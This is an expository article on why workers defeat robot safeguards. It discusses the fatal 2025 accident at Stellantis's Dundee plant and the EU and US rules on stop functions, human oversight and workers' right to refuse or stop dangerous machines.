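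*The defeating of protective devices on machines* (DGUV, 2015) lists a matrix for assessing the incentive to bypass protective devices, and the insurers' research institute now offers a web application for the same purpose. The example below applies the same idea to one robot task. Its figures are invented, and its steps are not the institute's own scoring method.

A robot drops about one part in every 200, and a technician has to find out why.

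1. **What does the job require?** The technician has to see the gripper close up at the moment it lets go.
2. **Can they do it in automatic operation with the gate shut?** No, because a conveyor hides the gripper from everywhere outside the fence.
3. **Can they do it in manual mode, inside the cell, with an enabling device?** Only slowly. If the gripper travels 4 meters per cycle at 2 meters per second, 200 cycles take about 7 minutes. At the manual limit of 250 millimeters per second, they take about 53 minutes, and a part that slips only under hard acceleration may never fall.
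4. **What would the technician gain with the gate interlock out of action?** About 46 minutes, and a view of the fault as it really happens.

Technicians have a very strong incentive to switch off safeguards when they cannot do their job with them on. More training would not reduce that incentive, but a camera aimed at the gripper or a transparent panel in the fence would, because technicians could then see the gripper from outside the cell.

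Clearing jams is different, because workers can do it safely but slowly. Suppose a robot jams six times a shift, and following the rules takes 4 minutes each time, including the walk to the main switch to fit a personal lock. With the gate interlock disabled, a worker can clear each jam in 1 minute. That saves 18 minutes, nearly 4 percent of an eight-hour shift. In the European factories where downtime reduced workers' bonuses, disabling the interlock would also have protected their pay.

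The danger is much harder to notice. If one such entry in 10,000 ended in an injury, a worker who made six entries a shift for 230 shifts would have about a 13 percent chance of being hurt that year. That is a very high risk for a job, but about seven in eight workers would finish the year unharmed, after 1,380 entries that seemed to show it was safe. This may partly explain why operators in the 2006 study rated the added hazard much lower than the inspectors did. Lüken and colleagues also found that people who defeated a safeguard often faced no consequences and benefited immediately from faster work.

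### The death of Ronald Adams

Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old machine repairman, died on April 7, 2025, at carmaker Stellantis's Dundee engine plant in Michigan. A motorized arm pinned him to a conveyor while he was doing maintenance nearby, according to *2025 Fatality Information*, a list from MIOSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator. MIOSHA says its entries reflect the first report of an accident, not the result of its investigation.

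World Socialist Web Site (2025), an openly partisan site that has campaigned on the case, describes the machine as a gantry that lifted engine parts from a conveyor and carried them to an industrial washer. Other accounts call it a robotic arm.

Most of the public detail comes from a lawsuit by Adams's widow, Shamenia Stewart-Adams. *Robot ubio radnika*, an August 2026 article in the Serbian newspaper Novosti, relays what the Detroit News found in the court papers. Adams was in a group converting the plant to a new four-cylinder engine. Two colleagues went on a break and left him working alone on the washer. A few minutes later one of them came back and found him trapped. They called an ambulance, and an electrician to raise the arm.

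Adams's estate claims that somebody used a special key to bypass the washer's safety mechanism electronically, and that this let Adams work on the washer while the equipment around it, including the arm, was not in a safe mode. The estate also alleges that the area lacked proper guards and safe working procedures. According to the court papers, a worker had reported two days before the accident that the robot system moved while in test mode.

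Fives Cinetic, which supplied the washer, replied that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe work procedures. The family's lawyer told the Detroit News that there is no evidence that Adams himself used the key. Stellantis asked the court to dismiss the suit, but the judge refused, so the case can continue. The ruling does not settle which account is right.

Workers have made wider allegations, which remain unproven. *One year since the death of Stellantis worker Ronald Adams Sr* (White, 2026), an article on the same campaigning site, reports testimony that bypass keys circulated in the plant with management's knowledge. According to the article, managers ordered workers after the death to hand in the keys or be fired. Workers also said that nobody had updated the signs marking the lockout points after the gantry moved to a new place in the plant.

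MIOSHA told White that an investigation can take longer when the agency has to take legal or administrative steps to get information. In July 2026, more than 15 months after Ronald Adams's death, a spokesperson said only that the "case remains open", according to the World Socialist Web Site's *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026).

Who used the key matters much less for prevention than for blame. If somebody else had used it, perhaps on an earlier shift, Adams could have seen a stationary gantry and had no way to tell that the usual protection was gone. DGUV considers permanently defeating a safeguard especially dangerous because it also endangers people who don't know about it.

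A personal lock on the gantry's own energy supply would have kept it still whatever had happened to the safety mechanism. If the workers are right about the signs, though, Adams could have locked the wrong switch. The lockout procedure requires the worker to try to start the machine in order to catch this mistake. The earlier fault report also matters, because if a machine moves in a mode that people rely on to keep it still, the employer has good reason to take it out of service until somebody finds the cause.

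### Misconduct or a badly designed machine

After an accident like this one, the employer or the supplier can usually point out that a safeguard existed and somebody deliberately removed it. *Corporate safety mantras fail*, an article on the car enthusiasts' site ClubAlfa, attributes that argument to the Dundee plant's attorneys, who reportedly say the accident would not have happened if nobody had purposefully defeated the safety protocols. The attribution is shaky because the site does not quote the attorneys directly and the wording is close to the supplier's reply.

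The argument has some merit. No designer can build a guard that withstands every determined attempt to bypass it, and a worker who bypasses one puts colleagues at risk without asking them. In the newer survey, 81 percent of respondents said nobody should tolerate the practice, and 49 percent wanted management to respond more harshly. Operators who underestimate the hazard may also choose badly even when the machine offers a good option.

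According to DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, people most often defeat safeguards because a shortcoming in the machine's safety concept makes it hard or impossible to maintain, set up, operate, troubleshoot or clean the machine. DGUV concludes that a machine counts as unsafe if it creates a high incentive to defeat its safeguards, and that companies must not operate it. This puts the main responsibility on those who built and bought the machine rather than on whoever removed the guard.

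The two sides disagree about whether the worker could have done the job in the time allowed with the safeguard working. If the worker could have, it is at least plausible to call switching it off misconduct. If not, the employer was relying on somebody to break the rule, whether or not any manager said so.

The survey mostly supports the design view. Defeats are concentrated in tasks that require people to see or move the machine with the guard open, whereas they would be spread across all kinds of work if careless individuals were the main cause. Twenty-one percent of respondents had also seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat safeguards, mostly while installing and testing machines. These staff know the machines well, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Permanent defeats fit the design view less well, because a technician who needs the gate open for an hour could restore the interlock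 afterward. An interlock stays disabled for months only if the employer doesn't check or doesn't mind.

Supervisors sometimes know that safeguards are being defeated. In a DGUV survey, 51 percent of respondents said a superior in their company had at some point been aware of a defeated safeguard, and only 17 percent gave a clear no. A worker is hardly breaking a rule in secret if the supervisor is watching and wants the line running. At the Western Australian mine where two driverless trucks drove off beside their crew, staff could override critical safety controls from within the system.

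The public court papers in the Dundee case hardly fit the misconduct account. The family blames missing guards and procedures, the supplier blames Stellantis's procedures, and neither claims that Adams was reckless.

### Testing the remedies

The jam example allows a rough comparison of technical remedies. The extra time workers spend following the rules is a simple measure of their incentive to switch safeguards off.

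| Change to the cell | Extra time per shift for following the rules |
|---|---|
| None | 18 minutes |
| Half as many jams | 9 minutes |
| Lockable switch beside the gate, so that a safe entry takes 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Opening in the fence through which workers clear the jam from outside in 1 minute | 0 minutes |

Better access from outside the cell is the strongest remedy because it can remove the need to enter. Any opening has to be too small or too far from the robot for a worker's arm to reach the danger, which may be difficult in a cramped cell. Reducing jams also helps, although only 29 percent of respondents named machines that need less maintenance among the most useful measures.

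A special operating mode suits jobs that require somebody to be inside while the robot moves. DGUV says that operators have an incentive to defeat safeguards when the manufacturer provides no safe mode, or only an inadequate one, for troubleshooting or setting up. The manual mode in which the technician needed 53 minutes was inadequate, for example. Engineers should time the actual job in the new mode before relying on it. The mode must also work as intended. If the report of movement in test mode at Dundee was accurate, workers there had a mode they could not trust.

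In the DGUV survey, 67 percent of respondents named a clear commitment by management among the most effective measures. The survey also has figures comparing companies where superiors tolerated defeating safeguards with companies where they did not.

| | Superiors tolerate it | Superiors do not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% | 48% lower |
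| Machines with safeguards defeated for certain tasks | 22.1% | 17.2% | 22% lower |
| All machines with defeated safeguards | 33.0% | 22.9% | 31% lower |
| Respondents who knew of an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% | 51% lower |

Strictness seems to reduce permanent defeats of safeguards much more than temporary ones. This makes sense because a manager walking through the plant can spot a gate that has been out of action for months, but a ban does not help a technician see the gripper. Respondents estimated that even in the strict companies, people had defeated safeguards on more than a fifth of machines.

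The true effect of strict management may be smaller than the table suggests. The same person estimated the defeats and reported what superiors knew, so a watchful safety officer would tend to report more of both. An accident can also reveal that a superior knew, which would link tolerance to accidents even if tolerance did not cause them. The strict group is also fairly small, about 140 people if it consists of those who gave a clear no. And a manager who bans defeating safeguards without changing the cell may only lead workers to hide it better.

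Respondents ranked intelligent safeguards first, at 72 percent. DGUV's examples are cameras that can tell people from machinery and controls that detect when somebody has defeated a safeguard. The cameras would reduce needless stops, as the learned monitor on the South Korean soldering line did. The controls could flag a cell that logs six jams a shift but has not registered an open gate for a week, which almost certainly means there is a problem. The report should go to somebody who can change the cell as well as discipline the crew, or workers will treat it as one more thing to get around.

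Preventing the defeat of safeguards costs least before the machine arrives. According to DGUV, 56 percent of respondents said their companies consider the risk of defeat when they buy machinery. The figure was 34 percent for companies with fewer than 50 employees and 65 percent for large ones. Small companies also had a higher share of machines with defeated safeguards, 37 percent compared with 23 percent. DGUV adds that everybody who found the practice acceptable, at least in exceptional cases, came from a small company. This cannot be right, because about 156 respondents found it acceptable and only about 117 respondents came from small companies.

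Lüken and colleagues recommend that buyers consult the operators and use a checklist that covers how easily people can bypass the safeguards. During the acceptance test for a robot cell, the buyer could time how long the supplier takes to clear a typical jam and trace a typical fault with every safeguard working.

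## Who may stop a robot: law and authority at work

An acceptance test shows whether a robot's stop functions work, but not whether anyone will use them. Workers who expect a reprimand or a smaller bonus for stopping the line may hesitate, and even a second's delay near a moving arm can be too long. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that stopping a dangerous system depends on institutions as much as on engineering. Perez asks what people can stop, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. The paper is mainly about AI agents, but the question of authority also arises wherever people work near robots.

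### What European law requires of the maker

From January 20, 2027, anyone who sells new machines in the EU must follow the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which replaces a 2006 directive. Its safety requirements, in Annex III, bind the maker rather than the employer.

Annex III requires one or more emergency stop devices that people can easily see and quickly reach. Pressing one must end the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. The device must work in every operating mode. Releasing it may make a restart possible but must not cause one. If several machines work together, the device must also stop any linked equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, such as a second arm moving through the same space.

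Makers may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. The section on stopping also does not apply to the travel of mobile machines, which have separate braking rules. The regulation therefore does not itself require a red button to halt a driverless cart moving down an aisle, although makers often fit one. The section would still cover the forks that crushed the dock coordinator in Washington State, since lowering them is not travel.

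For a worker inside a cell, the rules on starting a robot may matter more than the stop button. The person at each control position must be able to check that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must block the start while somebody is there. The maker may rely on a warning signal only if neither is possible, and the signal must leave people time to get out or prevent the start. In the December 2024 accident, a coworker reset a robot from a panel without knowing that an 18-year-old was inside. Under these rules, the maker would have had to give that coworker a full view of the enclosure or fit a sensor that blocked the start, if either was possible. By contrast, the US appeals court in the General Motors case accepted warnings and time delays as sufficient notice.

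A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stop if this creates no hazard. Safety then depends largely on how well the maker has foreseen where people will stand or kneel.

Every machine also needs isolators, the switches and valves that cut it off from its energy sources. They must accept a lock if restoring the energy could endanger someone, or if a worker cannot check from every accessible point that the energy is still off. Workers must be able to release stored energy without risk. Some circuits may stay live, for example to hold a part in place, if the maker takes special steps to protect people. These requirements make lockout possible, but workers still depend on their employer for a lock and the time to use it.

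The regulation also makes it harder to hide that someone has bypassed a safeguard. Guards must not be easy to bypass, and machines must collect evidence of any change to their software or settings. If somebody bypassed a safety mechanism electronically, as the family of Ronald Adams alleges happened at Dundee, a machine built to these rules might hold evidence of it. Machines that learn must also be able to record how their safety software reached its decisions and keep the data for a year. However, these records are only for showing authorities that the machine complies, so the regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them.

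### What a remote supervisor must be able to see and do

Annex III has extra requirements for autonomous mobile machinery. The European Union defines this as mobile machinery with a mode in which it handles all essential safety functions in its area without an operator's permanent interaction. The definition covers driverless carts and mine loaders but not fixed arms. Where relevant, the maker must provide a supervisory function, a remote link through which a supervisor receives information and gives limited orders.

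Section 3.2.4 allows the supervisor to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The system may accept these orders only while the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. The information the supervisor receives must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and must alert the supervisor to present or imminent dangerous situations that need intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

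The list of orders does not include steering, so someone who fills a loader's bucket by remote control counts as a driver, and stricter rules apply. The machine must stop by itself if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

Under section 3.2.4, the system may accept certain orders, including the order to stop, only while the supervisor can see the area. Read literally, the section would prevent a supervisor whose video has just failed from stopping the machine. The drafters are unlikely to have meant this, and the simplest solution is for the machine to stop by itself when it loses the video link.

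The regulation describes supervision as "non permanent", and another clause directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration. Both fit the evidence that people are poor at watching for rare events. But Annex III sets no response time and no limit on the number of machines per supervisor. It requires the supervisory function to be active but does not require a person at the console, so a supervisor who checks four vehicles in turn could comply.

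The machine and its surroundings must therefore protect people in the vehicle's path. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order. The machine must also either run inside an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, as mine loaders do, or detect nearby people and obstacles. It must do both if the risk assessment calls for it.

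A remote start is the hardest order to give safely because a loader's camera shows only part of a tunnel, and barriers don't detect anyone who enters during a power dip. If regulators apply the words "complete and accurate view" strictly, a mine will need either cameras throughout the zone or a search on foot before each restart after a barrier fault.

### Why machinery left the AI Act's direct rules

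Robots with AI in their safety systems were also due to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, AI is high-risk if, among other cases, it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The Act's article on human oversight requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, override them and bring them to a halt in a safe state. According to the law firm Cooley, these duties were to apply from August 2, 2027 to AI built into products such as machinery.

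The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on July 24, 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where almost none of the high-risk duties apply directly. It did so before those duties took effect. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

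The amendment also clarified what counts as a safety component. A learned monitor like the one on the South Korean soldering line would qualify because its purpose is to protect people. Software that only plans a faster path for the arm would also qualify if its failure could endanger someone, as it often could when people work nearby.

The argument for putting machinery under a single set of rules is that it spares makers a double assessment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Its maker might have had to assess the AI under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. A single set of rules should be cheaper and leave less room for contradictions. But the saving may be smaller than it sounds because, according to the amending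 regulation, the AI Act already let makers include AI checks in their existing risk and quality procedures.

The main objection to the change is that, for about 18 months from January 2027, makers can sell AI-controlled robots without meeting the AI Act's oversight requirements or any equivalent. The Machinery Regulation already imposes some related requirements. For example, machines that learn may not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. However, it requires a supervisory function only for mobile machines, so a fixed arm that plans its own movements has no comparable requirement.

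The gap is not limited to machinery, since the same amendment delayed the high-risk duties for AI in all regulated products until August 2028. AI in toys or medical devices will come under the AI Act on that date even if the Commission is late, while robots will have to wait for the Commission's text, which the European Parliament or the Council can still block. EUROGIP cautions that the effect of the change depends on the precise content of that text. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the machinery amendment as introduced at short notice and contentious for a long time.

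The loss of employers' duties is more lasting. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organizations must also suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, and tell workers and their representatives before using it at a workplace. The European Union's list of provisions for the Commission to carry over does not include Article 26, which is logical because the Machinery Regulation is addressed mainly to makers. As a result, robot makers will have to make oversight possible, but nothing in the new arrangement obliges employers to give overseers the authority to act.

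### A European worker's right to act

European workers get some of that authority from the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, which member states carry out through national legislation. Employers must enable workers to stop work and leave in serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, and may not penalize them for leaving. Workers who cannot reach their supervisor must also be able to take appropriate steps against serious and imminent danger to themselves or others. The employer may not penalize them for this unless they act carelessly or negligently.

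A warehouse worker who sees a colleague pinned by a robot and hits the nearest stop button is responding to imminent danger. If a worker stops a robot because its movements look slightly odd, the danger may not be imminent.

Workers' representatives can negotiate clearer rules on stopping robots. In Germany, employees elect works councils, which have a right to co-decide on accident prevention rules where the law leaves the employer a choice. A council could use that right to settle who may stop each robot and who has to approve the restart. In factories where downtime cuts pay, it could also press for workers to keep their bonus during a safety stop.

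### The narrow right to refuse in the United States

OSHA has no standard specific to robots. It relies on general rules such as lockout, and on every employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Workers have a limited right to refuse dangerous work under a Labor Department regulation, which the Supreme Court upheld unanimously in 1980.

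The U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) concerned an appliance plant in Marion, Ohio. A wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught objects that fell from overhead conveyors, and maintenance workers sometimes had to step on it. Several had fallen partly through it, and on June 28, 1974, one fell to his death.

Two of his colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, took their concerns to the maintenance superintendent and then the safety director, and Deemer called OSHA. The next night their foreman told them to work on a section of the old screen. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours and put written reprimands in their files. The Supreme Court ruled on the case more than five and a half years later.

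The regulation protects a refusal only under these conditions:

- The worker acts in good faith and has no reasonable alternative.
- A reasonable person would conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury.
- There is too little time to remove the danger through OSHA's normal procedures.
- Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer has not done so.

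Perez summarizes this as a right to refuse work that the employee reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. The summary is accurate but omits the other conditions, any of which could determine the outcome of a case involving a robot.

Suppose a supervisor tells a worker to clear a jam in a cell whose gate interlock is not working, and will not let the worker lock out the power. The robot may start at any signal, and OSHA cannot arrive within minutes, so the regulation would probably protect a refusal. OSHA also says the worker must have had no reasonable, safe alternative assignment, so a worker offered other safe work should take it.

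The refusal would not stop the robot, however, and the supervisor could send somebody else in. The Supreme Court noted that the regulation does not let employees order the employer to correct a hazard, and does not require employers to pay people who refuse. It also covers only workers who decline to expose themselves to a hazard, so a worker who stops a line to protect a colleague would need another source of protection.

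The regulation also applies only when the danger is much greater than the level at which a stop makes economic sense. Suppose stopping a robot costs $1,000 in lost output and preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the value that US agencies use. A stop is then worthwhile if the chance of a death is above one in 10,000 ($1,000 ÷ $10 million). A court would hardly call a risk that small a real danger of death. When the risk is between that level and an obvious threat, the worker depends on the employer's own policy or a union contract. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* says the agency cannot enforce union contracts that give a right to refuse, so the union would have to enforce them itself.

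### Who can order a shutdown

An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close a robot cell, as Perez notes and the Supreme Court's opinion confirms. The inspector must warn the employer and the workers, and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. If the Secretary wrongly declines, an affected worker can sue to force the request. Congress considered letting the Labor Department shut plants down temporarily but rejected the idea. In most cases, the law relies on employers to remove the danger once warned. This may work for a missing fence, but it is too slow when a robot is about to restart.

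Perez notes that many other safety regulators, including those enforcing federal mining law, can stop an operation directly. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out of the affected area at once. Inspectors therefore have more power to protect workers near a driverless loader in a mine than workers near a factory robot.

California went further for petroleum refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. According to Perez, the state's refinery rule requires employers to ensure that any employee can recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and that the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. The California Department of Industrial Relations' text limits the rule to processes within petroleum refineries, so it does not cover robot cells in other plants. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill SB 966 lists the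 same two powers and the authority to refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. The bill would also let contractors' employees refuse such a task or recommend a shutdown.

Refineries have good reason to separate recommending a shutdown from ordering one, because an abrupt stop can itself cause a release or a runaway reaction. Stopping a fixed arm with working brakes doesn't carry that risk, so everyone near it should be free to press the stop button. A two-legged humanoid is more like a refinery, since a badly timed stop can make it fall. But few workplaces will have a qualified operator beside every humanoid, so makers should provide a button that anyone can safely press to trigger a controlled stop.

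### Whether people use the authority they have

People do not always press a stop button, even when anyone is allowed to. Perez describes the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and was caught in the steps, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence that the campaign worked, since the bystanders in July may have been more attentive, but a reminder costs almost nothing.

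Trained professionals also carry on when they should stop. According to a 2017 report for the Flight Safety Foundation, cited by Perez, pilots break off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. Lack of permission cannot explain the other 97 percent, because pilots have the authority to break off. Most of those flights presumably land safely, which makes the next unstable approach look acceptable. Workers who clear jams with the interlock disabled get the same misleading reassurance.

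People may lack the technical means to stop a robot more often than they lack the authority. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the obstacle was usually a lack of legal authority for harms such as deepfakes and fraud, and a lack of technical capacity for physical harms, such as those from vehicles and robots.

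The 80 percent estimate is probably too high for dangerous situations in general, because there is rarely an incident to record when someone stops a system in time. The finding about physical harms is more plausible, because permission to stop a fast arm does not give the person beside it more time to do so.

The authority to stop a robot is most useful before the robot moves, when somebody notices a disabled interlock, an unexplained movement or a missing colleague. According to the court papers in the Dundee case, a worker reported that the robot system had moved in test mode two days before Adams died. If that worker had been free to lock the system out until someone found the cause, they would have had two days to do so.
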